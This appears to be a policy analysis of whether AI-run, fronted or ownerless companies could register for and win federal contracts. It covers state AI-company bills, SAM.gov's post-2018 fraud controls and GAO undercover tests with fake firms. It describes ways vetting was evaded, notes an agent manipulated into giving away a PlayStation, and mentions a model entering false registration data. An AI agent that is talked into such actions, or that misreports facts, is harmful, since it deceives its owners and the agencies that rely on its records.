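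The Tennessee bill's sponsors had companies in mind, and Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* cites the appointment of AI-powered robots as chief executives. But the bill only changes a definition and does not forbid a company from following a program's decisions. AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it that month, but The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June.

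The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* comes much closer to the problem because it deals with control. It would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager, or to a "similar role", in any legal entity. If an operating agreement gave software all the decisions but no title, the software would probably still count as holding a "similar role". The bill would also attribute an AI system's assets to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, so the law would treat a human or company as the principal even if the papers named none.

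An AI-operated company could probably operate under these rules. The Ohio woman who owns a captioning firm could remain its manager and leave the daily work to her agents, although the bill would require proper oversight of any AI that could foreseeably affect people's welfare or property. The bill has moved slowly. The Ohio House of Representatives' tracking page, *House Bill 469* (2025), lists three committee hearings, the last on November 13, 2025. Even if the bill passed, a founder could form the company in Virginia, and the internal affairs doctrine would make it hard for Ohio to interfere with its management.

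### Long enough to seek a contract?

Ninety days is probably long enough to bid for a small contract, since registration in SAM.gov should take about two weeks at most and an agency using simplified procedures could choose a supplier within weeks. But it is too short to perform a year-long contract for captioning videos. A contracting officer who knew the bidder might dissolve after three months would have good reason to find it nonresponsible. An operating agreement that removed the limit might address this, but the officer would be relying on a reading of the statute that scholars still consider uncertain. Winding up might give a dissolved company time to finish work it had already begun, but the company would be in a poor position to seek more.

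Federal paperwork would cause trouble sooner. The founder could obtain a taxpayer number and register the company before resigning. After that, the company would have to report a change of responsible party to the IRS within 60 days, and it would have no individual to name. It would also need a person to act as entity administrator in SAM.gov and, for a set-aside, would have to show that it was independently owned. If it left the founder's name on these records, it would be naming someone who no longer had any control, as a fronted company does. An ownerless AI company could therefore probably exist long enough to submit a bid, but it could not stay registered for long on truthful records.

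## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by AI

Bayern's memberless company depends on a disputed reading of statutes that legislators wrote with people in mind. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated June 2, would let an AI agent openly manage a company that has an owner on record. The bill would create a legal form called the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised program in which companies test something new while the state waives some of its rules.

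The idea goes back to a joint resolution of July 2025. According to the Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), the resolution was a first step, and the sandbox still needed its own law. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) set up a subcommittee under one of its members, Patrick Callahan, to work on the rules. The bill's principal drafter is John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, according to the local news site Spotlight Delaware. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on November 19 that nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature.

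### Forming and running an AIC

Suppose the Ohio woman who owns a captioning firm wants to run it as an AIC. She would have to form a Delaware LLC, which would apply to the sandbox and then become the AIC's sole member, or owner. The draft allows a member to be an individual or a Delaware company, but only an entity formed in Delaware can apply, and the definition of "entity" excludes individuals.

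The application form must ask for a testing plan, a plan for winding the test down, a list of the state rules that the applicant wants waived, and any criminal or regulatory record of the applicant and its key personnel. The applicant must also swear that it can shut the AI agent down. A committee of state officials, lawyers and AI specialists normally has 30 days to decide.

If the committee agrees, the LLC files a certificate of formation. This public document names the AIC and its member, describes the company's purpose, and states that an AI agent manages the business. The company's name must contain "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for. An AIC can have only one member, and that member cannot be another AIC.

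The AI agent is the company's manager and has legal authority to act for it. The agent must document everything it does in a signed record. The member names an individual, called the member representative, to act on the member's behalf. The draft defines an individual as "a living human being".

The member must also put in enough cash to make the AIC "adequately capitalized". The company must be a going concern, have enough capital for its line of business, and be able to pay its debts as they fall due. It must also hold a minimum amount in cash or near-cash, and its total assets must exceed its liabilities plus that minimum. The Secretary of State would set the minimum. If it were $50,000 and the captioning company owed $30,000, the company would need more than $80,000 in assets, including at least $50,000 in cash or near-cash.

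A test can last at most 24 months from the day the state issues a registration number. The program closes 30 months after it starts, so a company that joined 12 months after the start would have at most 18 months.

### When the member dies, sells or dissolves

Bayern's technique would not work for an AIC, because an AIC cannot outlive its last member except to wind up its affairs.

| Event | Effect on the AIC |
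|---|---|
| The member dissolves, goes bankrupt or, if an individual, dies | Membership ends automatically, and the AIC dissolves because it has no member |
| The member sells its interest | The sale is void unless the whole interest goes to an eligible buyer and the company amends its certificate and operating agreement |
| The company loses its AI agent | The member must run the business and appoint another agent within 30 days; after that, a court can dissolve the company |
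| The Secretary of State has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the rules | The Secretary can end the test immediately and order the company to dissolve |

The draft has no provision for a member to resign, so a founder who wanted to leave would have to find an eligible successor or close the company. Many states let an ordinary LLC go 90 days without members, but the draft gives an AIC no such period, and the operating agreement cannot add one. A dissolved AIC may keep trading for a reasonable time to preserve the value of its assets, which might be long enough to finish a batch of captions.

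The rule on a member's death would rarely matter in the sandbox, where applicants must be entities. If the Ohio woman died, her LLC would still be the member. The AI agent could keep making captions and sending invoices while her executor worked out who controlled the LLC, and the AIC would dissolve only if the LLC did. If she had also been the member representative, the AIC would have five days to give its registered agent (the local office that accepts its legal papers) the name of a new representative. But the lack of a representative would not automatically dissolve the AIC.

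### Whether the chain of ownership ends in a human

The draft guarantees that an AIC has an owner, but not that a human ultimately owns it. The owner (the AIC's member) can be a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC, and the draft has no rule about who must own the member.

The ban on one AIC owning another prevents only the simplest ownership loop. An LLC owned by an AIC is not itself an AIC, so on the wording alone it could probably be a member of one. Bayern's second device, a pair of LLCs that own each other, would raise the same problem if Delaware's LLC law permitted it.

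The applicant must name an individual as its point of contact, and the AIC must give its registered agent the name of the member representative. By accepting the role, the representative consents to the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts. But neither person has to own any of the business, be liable for its debts or supervise the AI, so the man in Nevada who rents out his name could fill both roles.

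The committee is therefore the main safeguard, because the draft bill leaves it to decide whether to ask who owns an applicant. It can request any information it considers necessary, and it could refuse an applicant that did not name a human owner. It could also add a question about beneficial owners to the application form, which would close most of the gap without changing the bill.

Legal scholars have proposed a similar company with a stricter ownership rule: AIs would run it, but humans would have to own it. This "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, would hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The proposal is meant to solve two identification problems. What the scholars call thin identity involves tracing each act of an AI to a human who can answer for it. Thick identity involves sorting AI agents into distinct, lasting units with stable goals, so that the law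 can govern them directly when their owners cannot fully control them.

An A-corp rule would settle the question the Delaware draft leaves open, since a chain of companies with no human at the end could not own an A-corp. It would be less effective against fronts, because the man in Nevada is human and could own an A-corp on paper. A buyer would still need some evidence of who controls the company.

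Thick identity matters to a government buyer because agencies judge contractors partly on their records. An AIC's name and registration number belong to the company, not the software. The operating agreement must summarize the agent's structure, abilities and training, but the member can change all of these without amending the agreement if the summary stays accurate. Good ratings the captioning company earned with one model would be weak evidence about the next. If an agency excluded the company from new awards, another company could use the same software. The scholars expect AIs to organize themselves into stable units inside each A-corp, but nobody has tested this.

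### An AIC as a federal contractor

The draft appears to let an AIC sell to the federal government. An AIC may do business only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity, and the draft's definition of an entity includes government agencies. The captioning company could therefore sell to a federal agency but not to a private individual who makes videos at home. The drafters may not have been thinking of public contracts, since the purpose of the sandbox is to give companies "limited access to the market in this State". It is unclear whether captioning videos for an office in Washington, D.C., would count as access to Delaware's market.

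Before dealing with an agency, the company would have to disclose its member's name and contact details, its registration number and the date the test should end, and explain that Delaware does not endorse the company. The contracting officer would know from the start that an AI managed the bidder, a fact that a fronted company would try to hide.

The test's end date could count against the company in the responsibility determination. A one-year captioning contract would fit into a 24-month test if the company won it early enough, but a contract with several option years would not. The draft requires the member to perform any continuing duties after the test or find someone else to perform them, but federal law generally bars a contractor from transferring its contract to another company without the government's consent.

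Under the draft, the AI agent would sign records itself, but the FAR defines a signature as an individual's symbol. Membership alone does not give anyone authority to act for an AIC, so the company would have to authorize a particular person to sign. The company would also be unlikely to qualify for set-asides that require a qualifying individual to control the daily business, because its certificate states that an AI agent controls it.

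Another objection, from the legal newsletter The Innovation Attorney, is that the duties to hold capital, keep a log and make disclosures do not determine whether the company is bound by a specific contract that the AI signed. The newsletter also describes a test under which the agent's compliance system must prove that the agent had authority, but the June draft contains no such test. The draft partly answers the objection by making the manager the company's agent and limiting the company's powers to its stated purpose. It also treats outsiders as knowing what is in the public filings. If the certificate mentioned only captions and the agent bid for translation work, the contracting officer could not easily claim to be unaware of the limit.

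The draft's rule on disputes could not work for a federal contract. It treats a counterparty that deals with an AIC after receiving the disclosures as agreeing that Delaware's Court of Chancery will hear any dispute. Under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, disputes over federal contracts go first to the contracting officer and then to a federal board or court.

Only Congress can consent to suits against the United States, so neither a state statute nor a contracting officer could subject the government to suit in a Delaware court. Federal procedure would almost certainly prevail, but the AIC would still have to send each agency a notice containing a term the agency could not accept, and a cautious officer might reject the bid for that reason. The draft avoids a similar conflict over which law applies, because Delaware law governs an AIC's contracts "unless the contract provides otherwise",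 and federal contracts normally do. An exception for government buyers would resolve the conflict over courts as well.

If the agency refused to pay, the AI could not sue by itself, because under the draft "only the member" may bring an action in the company's name to enforce its rights. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a broader power, under which an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction". The draft's version is better for a government buyer because somebody other than the software has to decide to go to court.

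If the AIC bills an agency $60,000 for captions it never made, the agency could pursue the company, but the member would not be liable merely for owning it. The member also would not be liable on the theory that the AIC was acting as the member's agent or instrument, as long as the company was adequately capitalized at the time.

The member loses its protection from liability if it used the company for fraud or a willful violation of law, or allowed business that it should have known was outside the stated purpose. "Willful" is broader here than in ordinary speech and includes conduct that a person should have known was of a prohibited kind. The member also remains liable under other laws for its own conduct, and a state statute cannot limit liability under the federal False Claims Act.

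The protection may be weaker than the drafters intended. A member must add capital whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalized, and creditors can enforce this duty. Because the capital test counts the company's liabilities, a large judgment could create a shortfall that the member would have to fill. Read literally, the duty would make the member pay many of the company's debts, which is hard to reconcile with Zeberkiewicz's comparison of the AIC to an ordinary LLC. But creditors can collect only what the member has, so if the Ohio woman's LLC owned nothing except the AIC, the agency might recover little from it.

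**Knowledge and intent.** Fraud cases usually depend on what somebody knew or intended, and a company run by software could argue that nobody knew anything. The draft counters this with two presumptions. An AI agent and its company are presumed to know any fact that the agent holds or can work out. The agent is also presumed to have intended its acts and any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. In a case about the missing captions, the company would probably have to show that its agent had not meant to overcharge.

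Neither presumption applies to the member. An agency could have a strong case against the company but no case against any of its owners. The presumptions are also part of Delaware company law, so they would not bind a federal court applying a federal fraud statute.

### The dispute over the bill

Patibanda-Sanchez, the secretary of state, and Nay, whose company Norm Ai leads the state's partnership with industry on the project, argued for the AIC in July 2026. They say that software can already trade on its own and that a ban would fail. If the activity has no lawful home in the United States, they expect it to move offshore, "beyond the reach of any court". They argue that a recognized company would give injured parties somebody to sue, with money set aside to pay them. Callahan had similarly told the subcommittee in June that nobody was clearly accountable if an AI agent's transaction went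 wrong.

This argument is stronger for private commerce than for public contracts. A federal agency can already refuse to deal with a bidder that it cannot identify. A person who wanted to hide behind an AI would be unlikely to apply to a program that requires names, records and a way to switch the agent off. The sandbox would mostly attract honest AI-operated companies, which can already do business as ordinary LLCs. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield would be their incentive to join.

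Critics have focused on that shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told the Financial Times that it seemed too generous and that its supporters had not adequately justified it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). An ordinary LLC also protects its owners, but the AIC would add protection from claims that the company was merely the owner's agent or instrument. Those may be the claims that matter most when an owner leaves software to run unsupervised.

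In *Delaware AIC*, Stan (2026) raises a conflict of interest, because the official who would run the program wrote the July article with the founder of the firm helping to build it. Under the draft, the Secretary of State would chair the committee, appoint two of its ten voting members, set the minimum capital and, as administrator, decide when to suspend a company. A suspended company could appeal only to the same committee. The draft rules out judicial review of the committee's decisions under the state's administrative procedure law and allows no other appeal.

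The state also has a financial interest. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Taxes and fees on companies already bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. LoPucki's warning that states compete for such fees applies well here, although the draft is much stricter than the laws that Bayern's technique relies on.

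Secrecy is another concern. Quinn notes that the bill would exempt many company filings from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. A competitor who lost a contract to an AIC could read the certificate of formation but not the application, the testing plan or the reports of failures. The Secretary could share these records with a federal agency but would not have to. Companies would have to keep their own records for at least two years after the test, but a fraud investigation can easily begin later than that.

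On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, about the bill, asking for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. The committee announced an investigation into the "potential for harm" and "lack of transparency" in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting state AI initiatives, according to TechSpot, and Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

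State legislators expect to take up the bill in 2027. It would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house, because Delaware's constitution requires that majority for a new tax or license fee. If it passed, the law would expire after three years unless the legislature extended it. The draft gives AICs "perpetual duration" but does not specify what would happen to a company, or its unfinished contracts, if the law expired.

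## Registering in SAM.gov after the 2018 payment fraud

An AI-run bidder would have to register in SAM.gov to win the captioning contract, whether it was an ordinary LLC or one of Delaware's proposed AICs. GSA tightened registration in 2018, after outsiders broke into real contractors' records on the site and used them to steal money that agencies owed the contractors. The new checks therefore targeted strangers tampering with a company's record, and they are much less useful for finding out who runs the company.

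### How the thieves redirected payments

Agencies pay into the bank account listed in SAM.gov, so a thief who can change a company's record can collect its payments without winning a contract or doing any work.

In March 2018, GSA's inspector general alerted the head of the agency to a vulnerability in SAM.gov (GSA OIG, 2018). That month, GSA disclosed that the inspector general's office was investigating redirected payments and said that "only a limited number of entities" were affected (FedScoop, *GSA IG investigating SAM.gov site fraud*). The thieves had stolen contractors' login details through spearphishing, which uses emails tailored to the victim (PubKGroup, *SAM.gov Hackers Used Spearphishing, Spoofing, Credential Theft*). Scott Freling, a government contracts lawyer, pointed out that GSA's announcement did not include the amount of money redirected.

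According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Found Guilty of Conspiracy to Steal Payments* (2022), a group sent emails to military suppliers between June and September 2018 that appeared to come from the government. Links in the emails led to copies of GSA's website, where victims typed in their login details. One victim handled government communications for a company that supplied jet fuel to American troops. The group used the stolen details to change government records, and on October 10 the Defense Department sent $23.5 million it owed the fuel company to the account of a used-car dealership in New Jersey.

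The dealership's owner, Hurriyet Arslan, had also set up a shell company for the scheme and hired someone to pose as its owner. When Arslan went to collect the $23.5 million, the bank released only part of it. A conspirator in Turkey then emailed him a doctored contract to show the bank as evidence that the dealership had won about $23 million of defense work. Arslan pleaded guilty in 2020, and a federal court convicted another conspirator, Sercan Oyuntur, in 2022.

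It is unclear whether this group was also behind the thefts that GSA disclosed in March. GSA had introduced most of its new controls by October, but the jet fuel theft does not show whether they failed, because the Justice Department did not name the systems that the group altered or explain how it got past any second login check. The bank's reluctance to pay out is the only control that clearly worked.

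### GSA's response

GSA shut down the registrations that appeared to be affected and told their owners to check the details before reactivating them. It also contacted every company whose bank details had changed in the previous 12 months. GSA's public notice, which a Washington state agency reposted as OMWBE's *Alleged Fraudulent Activity in SAM* (2018), lists several new controls:

- From March 22, a new registrant had to mail in an original notarized letter naming its entity administrator. Companies updating or renewing an existing registration had to do the same from April 27.
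- From June 29, users had to sign in through Login.gov, the government's shared login service, with a password and a second factor such as a code sent to a phone.
- From the end of June, entity administrators would get an alert when their company's bank details changed.
- SAM.gov hid some of the data in a company's record even from the company's own users, and a parent company had to approve new registrations for its subsidiaries.

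At first, GSA would not activate a registration until it had approved the company's letter, but from June 29 it activated the registration first and gave the company 30 days to send it.

The login codes and bank alerts are meant for a person who would notice something odd. In an AI-operated company, agents may read the owner's email, so a thief who deceived the agent handling the inbox might get past both the login check and the alert. This is a realistic worry, since journalists talked the shopkeeping agent in Project Vend into giving away a PlayStation. The Ohio woman who owns the captioning firm would be safer if only she received the codes and alerts.

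### The registration steps

Registration starts with entity validation, in which a service independently confirms that a company exists, is located where it says it is, and does not already have a SAM.gov record. The service compares the company's name and address with its own data, and some companies must also upload documents. GSA's *Improvements Coming Soon to the Entity Validation Process in SAM.gov* (2022) calls validation "a vital security step that helps prevent fraud". GAO has used invented companies to test whether similar federal checks work. But validation does not identify a living person, and a real company with no one in charge would probably pass.

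SAM.gov then assigns the company a unique entity ID without any further check. Agencies use the ID to track the company across contracts and payments. Until April 2022, SAM.gov relied on numbers from Dun & Bradstreet, a private business-data firm. The ID belongs to the company, so it would not change if the company replaced its AI agents or if the owner stopped supervising them.

In the next step, the taxpayer check, the company enters its taxpayer number and signs a consent form, and the IRS compares the number and name with its own records. A match shows that the IRS issued that number to a company of that name, but not whether the responsible party is still with the company or ever ran it.

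The company also enters its bank details. GSA's *Supporting Statement for Information Collection* (2025) lists the outside checks a registration must pass before it becomes active. They involve the IRS and the Defense Logistics Agency, but no bank. To change the bank details later, a user needs the account information already on record, according to GSA's *Keeping Your SAM.gov Registration Current* (2023). This makes a stolen login less useful to an outsider, but it does not hinder anyone who runs the company and has its bank statements.

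The Defense Logistics Agency then gives a new registrant a Commercial and Government Entity (CAGE) code, a supplier number that civilian agencies also use. When a company updates its registration, the agency validates the existing code again, which provides another check on the company and its location. Registrants report which other companies own them, but that does not reveal which people control them.

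Finally, the company makes its representations and certifications, which are formal statements about matters such as its size, ownership and legal record. SAM.gov accepts most of these without checking them, and the main deterrent to lying is the penalty. The company also names points of contact. An agency can phone them, but a listing doesn't prove that the person runs the company or even exists.

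GSA has been rebuilding the registration pages but has changed little of what it checks. GSA's *Improvements to SAM.gov Entity Registration Process Coming Starting Jun 23, 2025* (2025) announced new sections for business and taxpayer information, with the same requirements and validation processes. Slides in GSA's *SAM.gov* (2026) show that by January 2026 the agency had moved the first two groups of registration pages to the new system, partly to prepare for the FAR overhaul. GovContractFinder's *What does GSA’s March 2026 SAM reps-and-certs update mean*, a page from a commercial vendor, reports that a new version of the representations and certifications followed on March 24. None of these changes appears to have added a check on who controls a company.

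### Does SAM.gov check who is signing in?

Login.gov offers agencies authentication, which confirms that whoever is signing in has the account's password and second factor, and identity proofing, which checks that the account belongs to a particular real person. Proofing can involve a driver's license or passport, a Social Security number and a facial match, or a visit to one of more than 18,000 post offices. According to Login.gov's *Program Roadmap* (2025), an agency can buy authentication alone or add basic or enhanced identity verification.

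SAM.gov requires authentication, but it is less clear whether it requires identity proofing. GSA planned to require proofing for every entity administrator outside the federal government. Nextgov's *GSA Wants a Real Person Associated With Every SAM Registration* (2021) reported that administrators would have to provide a photo ID, a Social Security number and a phone number by the end of September 2022. More than 20,000 had already done so voluntarily. However, GSA had not set firm dates, and there appears to be no public announcement that the requirement took effect.

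SAM.gov can accept a verified identity from Login.gov, and in 2025 it displayed a message to users who had one. This shows that some users go through identity proofing, but it does not establish that all of them must. Login.gov's help page for the site, *System for Award Management (SAM)*, describes the service as "for secure sign in only". That is weak evidence that proofing is not required, because the page mainly tells users where to get help.

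SAM.gov probably does not require identity proofing for everyone who controls a registration. The best evidence is GSA's 2025 supporting statement. GSA considered five ways to prevent another fraud like the one in 2018, including a technical identity check on SAM.gov users. It rejected that option because knowing who a user is "does not indicate an authority to act on behalf of an entity". The objection is sound, but it shows only that an identity check is not enough by itself.

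Identity proofing would not cost the government much. Login.gov charges agencies $3 per active user in the first year of verification, while authentication starts at 10 cents per monthly user. Proofing would mean more work for users, and some honest people would fail. Login.gov's figures suggest that one in ten American adults has no valid driver's license or state ID.

Auditors have criticized Login.gov itself. *SAM to SCAM?* (Meggitt) recounts that GSA's inspector general found the agency had misled others about whether Login.gov met federal identity standards, although the inspector general's report did not mention SAM.gov. By December 2025, Login.gov had passed an independent assessment against an earlier version of those standards. But in July 2026 a GAO director, Marisol Cruz Cain, told a House subcommittee that agencies had reported a high failure rate and a lack of fraud controls.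 *Login-dot-gov explores more device fingerprinting to combat fraud, AI agents and bots* (Will, 2026) reports that she also credited GSA with taking the problems seriously.

According to a GSA announcement, OMB has since directed agencies to use Login.gov to verify users' identities as well as to sign them in. This gives GSA a reason to revive its 2021 plan for SAM.gov.

### The entity administrator and the notarized letter

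The entity administrator decides who else can work on a company's registration. Many companies had been letting outside registration services hold this role, but since March 3, 2023, only an employee, officer or board member of the company can hold it. GSA's *A Change in SAM.gov will Affect Access for Some Entity Administrators* (2023) explains that the restriction was meant to keep the company "in control of and accountable for" changes to its record.

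Those services can still do most of the registration work. An outsider gets a lesser role called Data Entry, which allows them to register a company, update its details and renew its registration, but not to give roles to other users or deactivate the registration. When a company registers or updates its record, the user must attest to their connection with it. GSA's bulletin does not mention checking this statement against payroll or company records.

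The notarized letter is the strongest evidence that a living person is involved, because an executive, officer, partner or other authorized signatory must sign it in front of a notary. The letter must give the company's name, address and unique entity ID, name the new administrator, and confirm that this person is authorized to act for the company. GSA describes the letter as a way to validate the administrator's identity, but the notary watches the signer and may never meet the administrator if they are different people.

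Most new companies no longer have to send a letter. According to its 2025 statement, GSA used to collect one for every registration but now does so only when a company no longer has an entity administrator, usually because the last one left. This is common. In a 2025 Federal Register notice, GSA estimated that it would receive 139,027 letters a year, although elsewhere in the notice it put the number of companies without an administrator at 90,000.

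GSA's reasoning about the letter is inconsistent. In its statement, GSA said it had considered electronic submission of notarized letters but found it insufficient to verify an administrator's identity, partly because someone could manipulate the document. GSA adopted it anyway, and companies now upload the letter to a help desk. GSA estimated that this costs the public $24.7 million a year, which is probably too high because it included both an in-house and an outside notary for every letter. At Login.gov's $3 price, verifying the identities of 139,027 administrators would cost about $417,000, not counting their time. But the letter also provides some evidence that the company has authorized the administrator, which an identity check cannot do.

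### Can an AI agent use the site?

SAM.gov's *Terms of Use* state that accounts "are for individual people, not groups", so an AI agent cannot properly have its own account or serve as entity administrator. It is less clear whether a person may let an agent use their account.

The terms forbid using a login for "data mining, bots, or other data gathering and extraction tools". This wording suggests the drafters had in mind programs that copy large amounts of data. The longer legal text also bans automated data gathering and web scraping, and accounts used this way can lose access to the site. An agent that signed in to scrape competitors' records would clearly violate the terms.

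Suppose instead that the Ohio woman has her agent sign in as her and update the firm's address. The agent is not gathering data, and she has the right to make the change, but another term prohibits "unauthorized attempts" to upload or change information and warns of prosecution under computer-crime law. She could argue that she authorized the change, while GSA could reply that it gave access to her and not to her software. The terms do not settle the question. They let approved software connect to some SAM.gov data through special system accounts, but that is not general permission for an agent to complete a registration. It would be safest for the agent to prepare the answers and for her to enter and certify them.

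GSA may soon be able to enforce a clearer rule. In August 2026 it asked companies for tools to improve Login.gov's device fingerprinting, which recognizes visitors by the characteristics of their browser, device and network. The agency wants the tools to work when people create accounts and sign in, and to detect AI agents based on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to Will. The project was still at the market research stage, with responses due on September 11.

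Such a tool could show that software was operating an account, but not whether a human had authorized it. It would flag the Ohio woman's agent when the agent changed her address, but it would not flag the man in Nevada, who rents his name to a fronted company, if he signed in himself and typed what he was told. GSA would need to decide whether to block a registration when the tool detects an agent or only ask the owner about it.

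### What each step would catch

The table shows how the current steps apply to the three kinds of AI-run bidder, provided that each company has valid formation papers and has not stolen another company's identity.

| Step | AI-operated company | Fronted company | Ownerless company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | The owner signs in | The front can sign in | A human user must sign in |
| Entity validation and ID | Passes | Passes | Probably passes while the state still recognizes it |
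| Taxpayer check | Passes | Passes | Name and number may match, but it has no true responsible party |
| Bank details | The owner opens the account | The front opens the account, and the bank may ask questions | The bank will want to know who is behind the company |
| CAGE code | Passes | Passes | Probably passes |
| Entity administrator | The owner or an employee can serve | The front qualifies on paper | Needs a human employee or officer |
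| Representations | The owner can check the answers | The front certifies answers he has not checked | No owner can vouch for the answers |

Registration is mostly routine for the AI-operated company. The main risk is that an agent enters something false, as one model did in Andon Labs' December trial, and the owner certifies it without reading it. She would need to check each answer against the company's documents before submitting it.

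The entity administrator rule makes registration harder for an ownerless company but does not rule it out. The administrator must be an employee, officer or board member, none of whom has to be an owner. A memberless LLC could in principle hire a human clerk, who could truthfully claim to be an employee and run the registration. Hiring a clerk would not solve the tax problem, because the IRS requires a responsible party who controls the company, and a clerk following the software's instructions does not control it.

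A founder who used Bayern's technique could avoid hiring a clerk at first by registering the company before resigning. After the resignation, SAM.gov's terms would require the founder to contact the company and the help desk immediately to give up the administrator role. Once the role was empty, the company would need a notarized letter from someone with authority to sign for it. GSA's narrowed letter requirement is therefore more useful than it looks, because it still applies when the last responsible person leaves. But it works only if the founder reports the departure, since the record would look normal to a contracting officer if the founder kept the role.

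An AIC would face a similar difficulty, although it has an owner. Its manager, an AI agent, could not hold a SAM.gov account, and its human member representative might not count as an officer or employee of the AIC itself. The AIC could solve this by giving the representative a formal post.

The fronted company is the hardest to catch because registration mainly establishes that a company exists. The man in Nevada has a real license and is really an officer of the company, so he would pass identity proofing and could sign a notarized letter. Arslan's shell company similarly used a hired stand-in as its owner in 2018. Proofing would still help after a fraud, because investigators would have a verified person to question.

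GSA was right that a person's identity does not prove their authority to act for a company, but even someone with that authority may not control the company. The man in Nevada may have full power to sign for a business that he does not understand and could not stop. To find out, somebody would have to ask him how the company priced its last bid, who can move its money, and how he would shut down its agents, and SAM.gov registration includes no such interview.

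## GAO's undercover tests with invented companies

GAO has tested several federal vetting systems by applying in the names of invented organizations. These tests are the closest thing to an experiment on whether a bidder with nobody behind it could pass the government's checks. The most relevant ones involved SBA's HUBZone program, which steers federal contracts to small firms in poor areas (officially "historically underutilized business zones").

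At the time, a firm qualified if US citizens owned and controlled it, at least 35 percent of its employees lived in a HUBZone, and its principal office, the one with the most employees, was also in a HUBZone. Contracting officers relied on SBA's certification when they awarded set-asides. Agencies reported committing about $8 billion to prime contracts with HUBZone firms in fiscal year 2007.

### The HUBZone tests of 2008 and 2010

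In early 2008, investigators invented four firms, along with their owners and employees, and applied using SBA's public guidance. When SBA asked for documents, the investigators forged them with ordinary hardware and software. SBA certified all four firms, according to GAO's *Hubzone Program* (2008). GAO's *Small Business Administration* (2010) reports that after SBA tightened its process, the investigators applied with four new firms and SBA certified three.

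| Test | Claimed principal office | What SBA asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Virtual office, $250 a month | Lease, proof of an employee's address, utility records, canceled checks | Certified in 3 weeks |
| 2008 | Rented mailbox | Explanation of a discrepancy | Certified in 4 weeks |
| 2008 | A Starbucks | Nothing | Certified in 2 weeks |
| 2008 | Rented mailbox | Explanation of a small discrepancy | Certified in 5 weeks |
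| 2010 | The Alamo, in Texas | Tax returns, birth certificates, rental agreement, payroll and bank records | Certified in about 7 months |
| 2010 | Storage unit in Florida | Lease, tax returns, partnership agreement, unemployment tax filings, payroll | Certified in 14 months |
| 2010 | A Texas city hall | Evidence of location, ownership and staff | Certified in 7 months |
| 2010 | Not stated | Similar documents, which SBA said never arrived | Abandoned after 4 months |

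SBA's controls did not stop the fourth application in the later test. GAO gave up on it after SBA kept saying it had not received documents that investigators had sent more than once. No reviewer in either test recognized that a firm was fictitious, although an internet search would have cast doubt on the addresses.

In July 2008, SBA's acting head, Jovita Carranza, told a House committee that the agency's management of the program "leaves considerable room for improvement" and outlined a long list of reforms, according to Government Executive's *Investigators detail mismanagement, fraud in SBA set-aside program* (2008). The main change in the later test was that SBA asked for more documents. It made three rounds of requests to the firm at the Alamo over five months and wanted bank statements that matched the wages the firm claimed to pay. Gregory Kutz, who led the investigation, said that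 certification took seven months and "numerous counterfeit documents", according to Government Executive's *Phony firm at historic landmark makes the cut for small biz program* (2010).

The extra documents added little evidence because they came from the applicant whose claims they were supposed to support. SBA asked the firm for copies, although the IRS would have known whether it had filed its tax returns, the bank whether it had paid wages, and the state whether it had reported any employees. GAO concluded that SBA did not adequately authenticate what applicants reported about themselves. For the 2008 test, at least, GAO blamed the lack of an effective fraud-prevention program.

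SBA officials replied that nobody could reasonably expect them to spot firms backed by forged documents. They said that applicants who submitted false affidavits would face prosecution, and that competitors would probably protest if a fraudulent firm won a HUBZone contract. The objection about prosecution is partly valid for human fraud, because most criminals would risk prosecution and GAO's investigators did not. An AI company with no owner would have nobody to prosecute, so the tests may model such a company better than they model an ordinary fraudster.

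Competitors would still have a reason to complain about an AI-run firm, but GAO's investigation of real HUBZone firms suggests that late discovery is a weak remedy. GAO referred to SBA 29 firms that it considered ineligible. SBA removed 16 from the program, 8 withdrew, and SBA found the other 5 compliant when it reviewed them. Between March 2009 and March 2010, 17 of the 29 received more than $66 million in new federal contracts, though some of that work was unrelated to the HUBZone program and not all of it was improper.

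### Inspectors who visited a staged office

GAO suggested that SBA visit applicants. A visit would certainly have exposed the application that gave the Alamo as its address, but another GAO test shows that visits can fail too. For GAO's *Medicare* (2008), investigators set up two fictitious medical equipment suppliers, one in Maryland and one in Virginia, and applied for the right to bill Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people.

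Medicare's screening contractor inspected suppliers' premises without notice, so the investigators rented two small offices for about $1,000 a month each, staffed them with undercover agents posing as salespeople, and bought a few props, including a wheelchair and a bedpan. They also got free taxpayer numbers from the IRS online using basic information such as each company's name and address.

The inspector worked through a checklist, took photographs and asked for missing documents. Medicare initially rejected both companies, partly because they had not shown that they could supply equipment. The investigators resubmitted the same forged contracts with imaginary wholesalers, and Medicare accepted them. The contractor called one wholesaler's number, which rang in GAO's own building, and accepted a vague message in reply. The Virginia company then passed Medicare's billing test with 27 sample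 claims worth $6,876.34.

Visits are still useful against cruder frauds. In December 2006, federal health inspectors visited 1,581 equipment suppliers in South Florida and found that almost a third had no office at the address they had given. Visits also force a fraudster to find premises and someone to staff them. An AI agent could not meet the inspector itself, so it would have to hire someone.

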